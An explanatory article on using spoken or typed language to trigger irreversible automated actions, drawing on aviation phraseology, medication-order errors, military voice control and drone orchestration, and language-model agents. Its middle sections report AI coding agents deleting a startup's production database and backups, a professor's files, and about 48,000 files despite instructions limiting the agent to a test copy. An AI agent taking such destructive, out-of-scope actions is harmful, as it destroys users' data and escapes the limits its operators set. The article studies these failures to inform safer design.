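# Natural language as a command channel for high-consequence automated actions

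## From words to an irreversible act

A command channel is the path from a person's words to a machine's action, including every check along the way. For most of the history of computing, the words had to follow a fixed code. People now also use ordinary language, as when an operator tells a drone where to fly, or a developer types a request and a program deletes files, pays a bill or changes a live service. Most of these actions do little harm when they go wrong, because someone can quickly reverse them. An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo, or that takes far more time, money or effort to undo than to check first. For these actions, the checks have to catch any mistake before the machine acts.

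An operator who maintains a company's servers, the computers that hold its data, might say, "Delete the old backup on server fifteen." The command passes through seven stages before the data is deleted, and each stage can fail in its own way.

| Stage | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Uttering or typing | The operator puts the wish into words | The operator means server sixteen and says fifteen |
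| Capture | A microphone and a speech recogniser, or a keyboard, turn the words into text | "Fifteen" comes out as "fifty" |
| Recognition as a command | Software classes the words as an order addressed to it | The operator was only telling a colleague what yesterday's ticket asked for |
| Interpretation | Software works out the action and its limits | "The old backup" becomes "everything older than a week" |
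| Tying to a target | Software matches the description to one stored object | Two backups are both old, and the software takes the first |
| Checking | A person or a program compares the planned act with the request | The operator presses "yes" without reading |
| Execution | The server removes the data | The deletion also removes other copies kept on the same disk |

Real systems merge some of these stages and repeat others. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) describes a similar sequence of eight states, from a machine that cannot yet receive input, through receiving, recognising and interpreting, to acting and reporting the result. The distinctions matter in practice because a user who gets no response cannot tell which stage failed. Many users then repeat themselves in an exaggerated voice, which makes a speech recogniser perform worse.

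An error at one stage usually looks normal at the next. Once "fifteen" has become "fifty", the remaining software can work without a fault and still destroy the wrong data. If the company has no server fifty, the command fails harmlessly, but if it has one, the command looks valid and only the operator knows it is wrong. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) similarly notes that in hospitals only the prescriber can verify that the nurse heard the order correctly. A check therefore has to compare the planned act with what the person wanted or with some independent fact about the world.

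### Mishearing and ambiguity

Mishearing means that the wrong words arrive. With ambiguity the right words arrive, and they fit more than one thing.

Nurses act on spoken orders, and hospitals have a long history of those orders being misheard. In one case the Advisory describes, a physician telephoned an order for 15 mg of hydralazine, a drug that lowers blood pressure. The nurse heard 50 mg and gave it, and the patient's blood pressure dropped significantly. In another, a patient received 50 mg of the painkiller Toradol when the prescriber had intended 15 mg. The confusion between 15 and 50 is well known enough that NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, guidance from an American council on medication errors, calls for prescribers to say the digits separately after the number, adding "one five" after "fifteen"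 and "five zero" after "fifty."

Machines also confuse numbers, though often not the same ones people do. *SpeakPay* (2026), which adapted a speech recogniser to payments spoken in Nepali, found exactly one wrong numeral in 25 of 60 test utterances. The most common error was an extra or missing zero, such as 50,000 for 5,000. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents that collect details such as names and phone numbers from callers, reviewers traced 42 of 81 failures to transcription and 16 to faulty logic.

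An instruction can be ambiguous even when it is transcribed perfectly. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the example of a request to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations are under that name. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) uses instructions built around phrases such as "the old one", which fit several objects equally well. The operator's "old backup" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean the oldest backup or the one that last night's copy replaced, and the operator may not notice the ambiguity because they have a particular file in mind.

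Mishearing and ambiguity need different remedies. If the machine repeats the command before acting, as pilots and nurses do in a readback, an operator who said "Delete the old backup on server fifteen" will notice the error at once when the machine says "fifty." But an accurate repetition will sound right even if the software has selected a different file from the one the operator meant. Repetition helps with ambiguity only if it adds information, such as the file's name or date.

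Typing avoids speech recognition errors, such as "fifteen" being heard as "fifty". People still make typing errors, and Brennan places a misspelt word at the same level of failure as speech that a recogniser receives but cannot parse. But the sender can usually see typed text and correct it before sending. Correctly typed commands can still do something the user didn't intend. Brennan describes a user who types a command to copy a report into "public", which he takes to be a directory, and then a second command to copy a budget there. No such directory exists, so the system writes the report to a file called "public" and then overwrites it with the budget. Every character was correct and both commands were legal, so the computer reported no error.

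### Agents, tool calls and the harness

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in response to text. It cannot delete anything by itself. It becomes a language-model agent when other software carries out some of what it writes. A tool call is a request the model writes, in a format that software can read, for an action such as running a search, deleting a file or sending a payment. The harness is the program around the model that runs these calls and passes questions to the user.

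Ji and colleagues describe a cycle in which the model proposes a call, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the process repeats until the task is finished. Given the operator's sentence, the model's first call might list the backups on server fifteen, and the harness returns two. The model then writes either a question to the operator or a second call that deletes one of the backups. Depending on its settings, the harness may prompt the operator for approval before running the second call, or run it without asking.

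In older voice interfaces, a designer decided in advance which phrase would trigger which operation. An agent decides the action, target and limits at the moment of use, based on the user's words and whatever its tools have returned. This is attractive because nobody has to foresee every phrase, but the agent can also fill a gap in the instruction with a plausible guess, leaving no visible sign that the gap existed.

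*Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with a chatbot's failures. When a chatbot misunderstands a question, the user reads the answer, sees the mistake and discards it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent may already have acted on its misunderstanding by the time the user sees it. An early wrong step also limits what the agent can do later. Once the backup is gone, for example, the agent can no longer compare it with the other.

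### What makes an act irreversible in practice

The verb in the command settles very little. Deleting a file may be trivial to reverse on one system and final on the next. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before:

- someone or something recorded the earlier state in full;
- whoever is acting already has the power to write that state back, without another person's help;
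- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log that records everything may meet the first condition but fail the other two. A deleted public message fails the third condition because its readers still know what it said.

Many actions can be only partly undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them: those that changed nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for, and those that cannot even be compensated for. A refund, for example, compensates for a wrong payment, but the payer still went without the money until it arrived.

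The most obvious obstacle to reversing an action is the lack of a copy. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the production database its customers were using. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* relays the founder's explanation that the cloud provider's interface let a single call erase a storage volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so they were deleted too. In November 2026, an agent that a law professor had asked to renumber pages deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, he recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them. The running example is worse in this respect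 than it looks, because a backup is often what makes other deletions reversible.

Effects on other people are harder to provide for. Waghmare and Sufi edited files, let a second writer make legitimate changes, and then restored the saved originals. The restoration succeeded, but it erased the second writer's work. An undo that was safe at first may do damage later, once other people have made changes.

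Automated actions may also leave people little time to intervene. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted 30 hours. Cross also reports a case from September 2026 in which an agent deleted roughly 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although its instructions limited it to a test copy. A person watching the screen could in principle have stopped that deletion partway, but this may not be possible when a single call erases a whole volume.

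### Grounding: enough evidence for the purpose at hand

The most useful general answer to how much checking is enough comes from the psychology of conversation. The Stanford psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-workers observed that uttering a sentence does not by itself communicate anything. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue that speakers and hearers try to establish a mutual belief that the hearer has understood "well enough for current purposes". Clark called this process grounding.

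A contribution to a conversation has two phases: one person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) distinguish four states the hearer may be in: she did not notice the utterance, she noticed it but did not hear it correctly, she heard the words correctly, or she understood what the speaker meant. A nurse who mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" is in the second state. An agent that receives the ambiguous phrase "the old backup" letter for letter has reached the third, but may not understand which backup the speaker means.

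Silence is poor evidence that a listener has understood. Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive signs of understanding, such as an "uh huh", unbroken attention, or a next turn that makes sense as a reply. The last of these takes no extra effort and is usually excellent evidence, since someone who answers a question has evidently understood it. For an irreversible command it is the worst sign available, because the next turn is the act itself and a misunderstanding would show only once the act was done. Brennan therefore proposed that for risky commands a system should show what it has understood one step before the risk arises. In her example, a mail program misrecognises "Read email messages" as "Delete email messages" and asks before going on.

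The amount of evidence should grow with what is at stake, and its form should fit the content. People repeat numbers and names, where the exact wording matters. When British directory enquiries gave customers a telephone number, they repeated it more than 70% of the time. For references to things, people often offer a different description. For example, when one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", the other asks whether he means Joe Wright. The operator's command contains one item of each kind, so "fifteen" should be repeated and "the old backup" should be described another way, perhaps by the file's date and size.

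Clark and Brennan hold that people in a conversation minimise their combined effort. A check that interrupts harmless commands adds effort with no visible benefit, and Brennan noted in 1998 that users learn to answer such requests for confirmation with an automatic "yes". The unread check in the table is therefore a predictable result of asking too often.

The theory does not fully apply to machines. Brennan reserved the term "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware of what they share. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that language models produce fewer grounding acts than people do and tend to presume common ground where people would build it. "Understood" from a model is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same word from a colleague. Even an operator who has been understood needs to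 check for errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cautions that answering an assistant's clarifying questions may leave users feeling understood and so less inclined to verify what comes next, even where errors remain.

### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about command channels comes from fields that rarely cite one another, and each covers only part of the path.

Aviation, medicine and other industries have recorded what people said to each other at work, with real consequences. These records are the best source on how trained people mishear and how often they catch the error. Collections of incidents, like most of the Pennsylvania cases, show that an error happens and what follows from it, but they give no error rate because nobody counted the orders that went well. Observation can supply a rate. The Advisory reports that physicians at Cincinnati Children's Hospital checked 70 spoken orders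 after a resident had entered them into a computer and found an error rate of 9.1%. (No whole number of orders out of 70 gives that figure, so the unit of counting is unclear.) In all these records the listener is a person, who may notice that a dose is absurd, whereas a speech recogniser will flag one only if someone has built in a test for it.

In trials of voice control, a machine receives the spoken command. Experimenters can vary noise, accent or vocabulary, and they can count errors exactly because they know what each speaker meant to say. These trials tend to be small and narrow (*SpeakPay* used 60 utterances), and many check only the transcript, not the action that would follow. One wrong word in twenty may be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the word is "please" or "fifteen".

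Agent benchmarks start roughly where those trials end. Ji and colleagues built 69 tasks from documented incidents and tool behaviour, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. They kept the environment fixed, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the wording. They also compared the state of the system before and after each run, which is a far better measure of a wrong act than whether the task looks finished. But the tasks are simplified and some services are simulated. The instructions are also typed and the agents run with approvals switched off, so the results don't show how often speech would have corrupted the command or how often a person would have stopped it. Such results also go out of date quickly. When a search showed one matching record and reported that a second existed, 23 of the 36 earlier agents that Zhao and colleagues tested went ahead in more than half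 of their runs, while the newest models never did.

A designer also cannot multiply the error rates from each field to get an overall rate, because errors at different stages are not independent. If a misheard number names a server that does not exist, a later stage stops the command without any extra check. If the number names a real server, the operator has to catch the mistake at the prompt, but the hurry that made them mumble may also make them miss it.

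## Deciding which actions may be triggered by words

A command channel can trigger only the actions connected to it, even when it misinterprets a command. So before choosing a microphone or a language model, the designer has to decide which actions people may start with words, which they may only set up with words, and which they must do some other way.

Three properties of an action bear on whether words may trigger it: reversibility, reach and timing. An action is reversible if someone can restore exactly what was there before, which takes more than having a copy. Its reach is how much it affects, from one file to every customer's records. If the harm comes hours after the command, someone may notice the mistake in time to stop it. In an urgent situation, such as when an aircraft is about to land, a slow check can itself do harm.

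A designer can use these properties to sort actions into three grades:

- Words may start the action. The software carries it out as soon as it has interpreted the command.
- Words may only prepare the action. The software works out the whole act and displays it, and a person then sets it off separately, for example with a switch.
- Words may not touch the action. The software that receives the words has no means of performing it.

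Designers of military aircraft have been making these choices since the 1980s.

### What pilots may say to an aircraft

The Eurofighter Typhoon, a fighter jet, accepts spoken commands through Direct Voice Input. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Under the Eurofighter's Hood*, the system has a vocabulary of about 200 words and controls about two dozen functions, including radar modes, displays, radio frequencies and target selection. Pilots do not lower the wheels, drop bombs or fire the gun by voice. A description quoted on a pilots' forum, in *Eurofighter Voice Control functions*, lists about 26 functions, all "non-critical", which pilots can also operate by other means. In SAE International's *Eurofighter Ergonomics* (2001), a manager at BAE Systems, one of the aircraft's makers, expected the uses of voice to grow, but the article described safety-critical systems and weapons release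 as unlikely additions.

Target selection is the surprising item on the list. The helmet that BAE Systems designed for the Typhoon lets a pilot look at several targets, lock on to them and then rank them by voice, according to Defence IQ's *New helmet enables Typhoon Pilots to look, lock-on and fire*. Spoken words can therefore influence what the pilot shoots at, but firing still requires a physical control. If the recogniser misheard the ranking, the pilot could deliberately press the switch and fire at the wrong target. The switch protects against this only if the pilot can see which target is ranked first before pressing it.

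British Army helicopters had a similar limit. According to Speech Technology's *British Army Eyes Speech Recognition System for Its Helicopters*, crews used voice only for functions that do not affect flight safety, such as changing a radio frequency or looking up a runway's length. Engineers began testing speech recognition in the helicopters in 2005 and at first struggled with noise. The limit applied even though they later reported solving that problem, so poor recognition was evidently not the only reason for it.

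These accounts give the rule but little of the reasoning behind it. *RAE Bedford's Experience of Using Direct Voice Input (DVI) in the Cockpit* (Cooke, 1990) is more useful. It describes trials that Britain's Royal Aerospace Establishment began in late 1981 on a BAC 1-11 airliner used as a flying laboratory. The engineers started with functions where a mistake would matter little and extended voice control only after the pilots had approved each step.

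In the first phase, pilots used voice to change the scale and orientation of an electronic map. A misrecognised word produced the wrong map, which the pilot could see and correct. But when the display did not change, the pilot could not tell whether the recogniser or the software behind it had failed, so the engineers added a small screen showing the recognised words. Cooke thought such feedback could be even more important for flight-critical tasks such as managing weapons.

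The second phase added the radios. To tune one, a pilot said "box three one three zero decimal seven enter", where "box three" meant the third radio and "enter" put the new frequency into use. The pilots already held down a switch while speaking, so the system could have treated the release of that switch as the end of the command and saved them a word. Cooke thought this would usually work but advised caution. The pilots found "enter" acceptable and told him it gave them the confidence of being in control.

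In the last phase, pilots changed the aircraft's route. As the pilot spoke, the map drew the new route in a different colour from the current one. A large error in latitude or longitude sent the line in an obviously wrong direction, which was much easier to notice than a wrong digit in a row of figures. The aircraft kept to the old route until the pilot said "execute".

This is a clear early example of using words to prepare an action and a separate step to commit to it, although in the trial the second step was also spoken. Saying "execute" gives the pilot a chance to catch a bad route, but the word passes through the same microphone and recogniser as the rest of the command. If the recogniser outputs "execute" in response to background noise or another conversation, the aircraft turns. A recognition error cannot trigger a separate physical button, which is a good reason to use one for the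 second step when the action is dangerous.

### Landing gear, where delay is also dangerous

The Typhoon's designers excluded the landing gear from voice control. *Safety in Single-Pilot Operations* (Carvalho, 2026) examines what could go wrong if it were included. The paper considers a proposed airliner that one pilot could land alone, using spoken commands for the landing gear, flaps and ground spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft after touchdown). Carvalho used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an early-design method that lists the commands in a system, identifies when each would be unsafe, and traces how that could happen. The analysis identifies hazards and sets requirements, but it does not measure how often the hazards would occur.

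Some of the hazards are specific to voice, such as a flight deck too noisy for the recogniser or two people speaking at once. Others also exist with ordinary levers, such as giving the command at the wrong moment or when the aircraft is flying too fast to change configuration safely. A program can guard against excessive speed by checking the airspeed before it acts, whichever control the pilot used.

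In one scenario, a pilot knows that noise has made the recogniser unavailable but keeps repeating the command. The pilot's workload rises, and the aircraft reaches the runway without being set up to land. Carvalho proposes training crews not to persist and giving them a procedure for the failure, in which they use the physical levers at once or, in critical situations, abandon the landing and climb away.

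Doing nothing when unsure is usually safe for a system that deletes files, but it may not be for one that controls an aircraft on final approach. Carvalho cites US Federal Aviation Administration figures in which approach and landing account for 46% of fatalities but only 4% of exposure time. An action that people may need urgently therefore needs a manual control, even if the designer also allows voice. Putting such an action in the "may not touch" grade would at least ensure that the crew always practises with the manual controls.

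### What trials of voice against hands have found

The best reason to allow voice is that it can save a lot of work. In one of Cooke's examples, air traffic control tells the pilot to fly directly to a point that is missing from the aircraft's database. Entering the point took 37 button pushes on the keyboard. To do it by voice, the pilot held down the switch, gave the point's name and coordinates, and said "execute". Cooke reports that voice was twice as fast and less frustrating, though he does not say how many pilots or attempts the comparison included. The keyboard was also a weak baseline. Cooke acknowledges that the engineers could have tried better keyboards, joysticks or touch-sensitive screens, but these would have required significant changes to the cockpit's design.

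Speech can lose its advantage when the manual control is good. In *Speech-based Natural Language Interface for UAV Trajectory Generation*, Meszaros, Chandarana and colleagues asked 14 people to build drone flight paths by choosing segments from a list of twelve. Each person built three paths by speech and the same three with a mouse, on similar screens. Users got 90.5% of the paths right with each method, or 38 of 42. Of the four wrong paths built by speech, three were wrong because the user gave the wrong segment and one because the system misinterpreted a correct one.

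Meszaros and colleagues take the lack of a significant difference as a sign that speech worked as well as the mouse. With only 14 users, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The paper also reports that ten users made mistakes by speech, which cannot be right if only four paths were wrong. The users had nothing else to do with their hands or eyes, so the trial did not test the situation in which voice should help most.

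Levulis, Kim and DeLucia (2016), in *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input on Multiple-UAV Monitoring*, studied a busier job, that of a Black Hawk helicopter commander who controls several drones while watching visual displays and communicating over radio channels. Touch, alone or combined with voice, did better than voice alone. Speaking frees the hands, but it competes with everything else the operator has to say and hear. The pilots in Cooke's trials had a related complaint, and rejected spoken feedback because there was already too much audio on the flight deck.

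Those pilots were happiest with voice and touch together. To add several points to a route, they could say where the new points should go instead of searching through menus, then pick the points on the map with a joystick and press a button on it to finish.

None of these trials involved an irreversible action. They support using voice to set up a complicated command when the user's hands are busy or the menus are bad, but provide no evidence that a person should be able to release a weapon or delete a database by voice.

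### Drones that take orders in ordinary language

Newer military systems accept much freer language than the Typhoon does. Anura, made by the American company Primordial Labs, breaks a spoken order into steps, sends them to a drone and tracks their progress. It does not use a large language model. In a demonstration described in the Army Times article *Voice-controlled drones a military game-changer, Primordial Labs says*, an operator with a headset and a push-to-talk radio told a small quadcopter to rise 125 feet and then move 50 metres north of a soccer goal. The company was due to supply at least 8,000 licences to US Army units for experiments in 2025.

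The orders shown for Anura concern movement and observation. C4ISRNET reported in 2023 that they covered route reconnaissance, area surveys and circling a point, and that the drone's maker called the system a technology demo. FlightGlobal reports that the operator presses the radio key to speak and, with the Black Hornet, a drone small enough for one soldier to carry, keeps a tablet with live video and touch controls. If the drone flies the wrong way, the operator can often see it and send it back. A drone that strays over an enemy position may be harder to recover, so the grade of even a movement order can depend on the surroundings.

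The Australian company Breaker Industries is building a similar system, Avalon, for the crews of Boxer armoured vehicles. *New human-machine interface will help Boxer punch above its weight* (Arthur, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a soldier with less than 30 minutes of training controlled a swarm of drones through the vehicle's standard headset while carrying out a commander's normal duties. The demonstration is a good argument for voice, but the report gives no count of wrong commands, and further trials are not due until mid-2027. Crews cannot yet control the Boxer itself by voice. Michael Irwin, a founder of Breaker, believes that a crew could one day tell the turret to watch a particular arc, and calls the remaining obstacles "cultural barriers". Carvalho's analysis gives reasons to doubt that culture is the only obstacle, at least for controls that must work in noise and on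 time.

The largest programme is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, and two partners offered 100 million dollars in prizes for software that would turn a commander's voice, text or touch-based input into instructions for a whole fleet. The Pentagon wants any servicemember to be able to give orders in plain English, without a specially trained pilot for each machine, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). This reduces the training needed, but the person giving the order may know less about what the machine will do with it.

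The competition has five phases, according to DroneDJ (2026), starting with software alone and moving through "target-related awareness and sharing" to what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination." NextGen Defense reports that the software must also stay within limits the operator sets and work without cloud access. In Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), a general leading the effort calls the human "the ethical decision maker" and wants that person always to understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement does not name any action that a person must perform by hand.

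Companies and officials have also proposed limiting what the language model may do. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the contest, that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authorising targets. Several defence officials also wanted generative AI limited to translation, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's unsuccessful bid also excluded autonomous targeting and weapons decisions, but The Decoder reports that its model, Claude, would have coordinated the fleets as well as translating commands, with humans able to monitor the system and shut it down.

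A model limited to translating orders doesn't choose targets, but it can still send a drone to the wrong place. If a commander says "search the buildings north of the bridge" and the model supplies coordinates for the buildings to the south, every later component may follow its instructions exactly and the drones will still search the wrong buildings. The translated order needs to be checked like any other prepared action, and how thoroughly depends on what the drones will do when they arrive.

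Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the department announced further progress on the programme and said it would publish the results of the challenge when it ends. Without those results, outsiders cannot judge how often the competing systems misinterpret an order.

In February 2026 Scout AI (2026) published a video in which its orchestrator, Fury, directed a ground vehicle and several drones to carry out an objective that a commander had stated in ordinary language. In TechSpot's account, the vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them detonated an explosive charge on an unarmed test truck. No person intervened in real time, so the commander's order was the last human step described before the strike, and the software cleared the detonation. The demonstration shows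 that a machine can carry out the whole sequence, but a single video released by the seller doesn't show how often the sequence would go wrong.

The Typhoon and Fury differ most in when a human last acts. A Typhoon pilot releases the weapon by hand, with the latest picture of the target. Fury's commander gave a spoken order for the whole mission in advance, and in the minutes that followed, the machines could misidentify something or encounter a change that the order did not cover.

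### Where the separate physical act belongs

Supporters of voice control have a serious objection to putting a switch on every important action. Lee Ritholtz, head of Primordial Labs, points out that a thousand people cannot control a swarm of a thousand drones, and that menus and buttons become unusable with so many objects on the screen. If an operator had to press a button for every movement of every drone, the swarm would lose much of its value, and the operator would probably start pressing without looking.

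The objection is much weaker for the final step alone. In Cooke's route change, nearly all of the 37 button pushes went into describing the new route, and only the last one made the aircraft follow it. If the pilot had used a button for that last step instead of saying "execute", he or she would have needed only one press and kept almost all the savings. A swarm operator could likewise describe a search by voice, let the software plan it, and have to take a physical action only when a drone is about to use a weapon.

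A physical control also allows exact timing. On the BAC 1-11, the recogniser took 2.6 seconds to respond after the pilot finished saying "go direct Delta Tango Yankee". Cooke wanted 0.25 seconds and notes that newer recognisers could respond that quickly, but a spoken command still takes effect only after the speaker has finished saying it.

The military sources show that designers chose to require a physical act and give some of their reasons, but none of these sources compares accidents with and without a separate switch. The main argument for the switch is that it works independently of the words, so one mistake in recognising or interpreting them cannot both prepare the action and trigger it.

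The same reasoning applies to typed commands. If an operator asks an agent to delete a backup and then types "yes" in the same conversation, the model interprets both messages. It might take a "yes" meant for another question as permission to delete. A separate act of confirmation should reach the harness or the server without passing through the model, for example through a button the model cannot operate. The button should appear beside the exact file it will delete, for the same reason the Typhoon pilot needs to see the target.

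### Grades for the server commands

The table below applies the three grades to requests the operator of server fifteen might make. In these examples, deleted data can be recovered only if a copy exists elsewhere.

| Request | Reversibility | Reach | Time available | What words may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "List the backups" | Nothing changes | None | No hurry | Start it |
| "Move the old backup to the holding folder", where files stay for 30 days | The operator can move it back | One backup | 30 days to notice a mistake | Start it |
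| "Delete the old backup", with a tested copy stored elsewhere | The operator can restore it from the copy | One backup | As long as the copy lasts | Start it, once the software has confirmed that the copy exists |
| "Delete the old backup", with no other copy | None | One backup and any data that only it can restore | None after deletion | Prepare it; the operator presses a separate button |
| "Keep backups for one day only" | The setting is reversible, but the deletions it causes are not | Every older backup on the server | Until the next automatic clean-up | Prepare it; the operator presses a separate button |
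| "Erase the whole disk" | None | Everything on the disk, possibly including live data | None after erasure | Nothing; an administrator does it through a separate account |
| "Stop the deletion" | The operator can start it again | One running task | Perhaps seconds | Start it, with a physical stop button as well |

The sentence "Delete the old backup" appears twice with different grades, so the software cannot assign a grade from the words alone. It has to choose a particular file first and then check whether that file has another copy. Even if it picks the wrong one of two old backups, the check still applies to the file it is about to delete.

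The request to keep backups for one day does not mention deletion, but it could delete more than the direct command would. A designer who grades only the obvious deletion command would miss this request, as well as any tool that can delete data as a side effect, which is how the backups were deleted in the PocketOS case.

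## Choosing between fixed phrases, free language and structured forms

After deciding what commands may do, a designer chooses how people may phrase them. There are three main designs. In a phraseology, the speaker uses prescribed words in a prescribed order, as pilots and air traffic controllers do. In free language, the speaker uses any words, and a model maps the request to an action. In a structured form, the user fills in named fields, such as "server" and "backup", and the software accepts only certain values in each.

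Every design requires a person or a model to turn a general intention into an exact action. With fixed phrases or a form, the person does this before sending the command, so a missing detail is visible as a missing word or an empty field. With free language, the model does it after receiving the command and can fill in a missing detail without anyone noticing.

### What a phraseology removes

Much of aviation's phraseology consists of fixes for particular confusions. The Flight Safety Foundation (1995) describes an earlier classification that sorted radio problems into ten categories. At least three of these arise from language itself: ambiguous phrases, transposed information and words that sound alike.

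Errors caused by similar sounds are the easiest to deal with. The letters B, D, P and T are hard to tell apart on a poor radio, so speakers say "Bravo", "Delta", "Papa" and "Tango". They say most numbers one digit at a time so that 15 isn't confused with 50, a practice also used for spoken prescriptions. Pilots also say "niner", because "nine" and "five" share a vowel. These methods don't prevent transposition, because a person who misreads 15 as 51 will clearly say "five one".

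A number can be ambiguous even when everyone hears it correctly. To a pilot, 230 could be a height (23,000 feet), a compass heading or an airspeed. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) therefore recommends that pilots say what a number measures when they repeat it, as in "Climbing to 230" instead of "Roger, 230".

Other rules reserve a word for one dangerous purpose. In artillery, "repeat" is an order to fire the same rounds again, so soldiers who miss a radio message ask the sender to "say again". Pilots use the same phrase. In aviation today, controllers say "take-off" only when they clear an aircraft to take off or cancel that clearance, and otherwise say "departure". The accident at Tenerife is the best-known argument for this rule.

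### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people. Low cloud hid both aircraft from the control tower. A KLM aircraft stood at one end of the runway, ready to take off, while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along the runway towards it.

The KLM crew had neither of the two permissions they needed: a route clearance, which sets out where to fly after departure, and a take-off clearance, which allows the aircraft to start its take-off run. In the transcript that accompanies the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the co-pilot told the tower in a single message that the aircraft was ready for take-off and waiting for its route clearance. The controller gave only the route clearance, but his message included the words "right turn after takeoff". The co-pilot repeated the route and added that they were "now at takeoff".

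The captain had released the brakes before the co-pilot finished speaking. The controller, who thought the aircraft was waiting at its take-off position, said "Okay" and, two seconds later, told the crew to stand by for take-off. At the same moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered and made a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit for almost four seconds. The KLM flight engineer then heard the Pan Am crew say they would report when they were clear of the runway, and asked whether they were still on it. The captain answered emphatically that they had gone. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after he released the brakes.

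Spain's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) attributes the accident fundamentally to the captain, who took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported its position, and gave the flight engineer a wrong answer. It lists "inadequate language" as a contributing factor, along with overlapping transmissions, the weather, unusual traffic and the captain's worry about exceeding his legal working hours.

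The timing supports this ranking. The captain had already begun the takeoff when the co-pilot said "We're now at takeoff", so the phrase did not cause the takeoff, but it kept the controller from realizing that it had begun. If the co-pilot had said "we are taking off", the controller would have had nearly half a minute to order a stop, although a heavy aircraft could have stopped safely only in the earlier part of that time.

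The controller's wording may have contributed more to the take-off. A crew in a hurry heard the word "takeoff" in a message that cleared them for something else. The Aviation Safety Network quotes a statement of probable cause that gives more weight to such a misunderstanding, according to which the KLM crew left in "absolute conviction" that they had permission, after both sides had used their usual terminology. Nobody can establish what the captain believed, but such mistakes are common. Cardosi and colleagues analysed 386 reports of communication errors and found that pilots' expectations were one of the most frequent factors, leading some to accept the clearance they expected instead of the one the controller gave.

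The Spanish investigators recommended keeping the word "take-off" out of the route clearance and leaving enough time between the route clearance and the take-off clearance. The gap would help even when people choose their words badly, because a crew is less likely to mistake one clearance for the other if it receives them at clearly separate times.

At Tenerife, a report that an aircraft was moving sounded like a report that it was waiting. The opposite confusion can occur when a request sounds like a report. In December 1988, a pilot north of Perth told Australian controllers that he was "Leaving Flight Level 370 for Flight Level 350", or descending from about 37,000 feet to 35,000. ATSB's *Boeing 747, 320 km North of Perth WA, 8 December 1988* (1989) explains that he was only asking for permission and stayed at his height until he received it. A phraseology therefore needs different wording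 for asking, ordering and reporting.

### Flying Tiger 66, 1989

On 19 February 1989, a Boeing 747 freighter was approaching Kuala Lumpur when the controller told the crew to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew understood "to four zero zero", or 400 feet, and descended into a hill. All four people on board died. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-249F N807FT, Sunday 19 February 1989* gives the misinterpreted clearance as the most probable cause.

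The controller had given the digits singly, which made the message more dangerous in this case because "two" sounds like "to", the word a listener expects after "descend". The correct phrase, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Fatal misunderstanding brought down Flying Tiger* (2017), was "Descend and maintain two thousand four hundred feet". That phrase makes no sense if a pilot hears "two" as "to". The cockpit recording also contains altitudes in three different forms, so the crew had no regular pattern that would have made "four zero zero" sound odd.

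A designer therefore has to test whole phrases, including the words on either side of a number. British controllers put a word between "to" and the figure, as in "descend to altitude two thousand feet". Even the wording that Cardosi and colleagues recommend, "Climbing to 230", puts "to" directly before "two".

Wording has a stronger claim to be the main cause here than at Tenerife, since this crew did what they thought the controller had told them. But several other defences also failed:

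- The crew answered "Okay, four zero zero", according to Code7700's *Flying Tiger Line 66*, which gave the controller a chance to notice the error.
- The published minimum height for that part of the approach was 2,400 feet. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter that the American accident investigators wrote while the Malaysian inquiry was still under way, adds that the lowest height allowed anywhere on the approach was 550 feet.
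- An alarm sounded in the cockpit to warn that the ground was close, and the crew did not respond properly. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists this together with poor crew coordination, poor visibility and a failure to follow the approach procedures and checklist.

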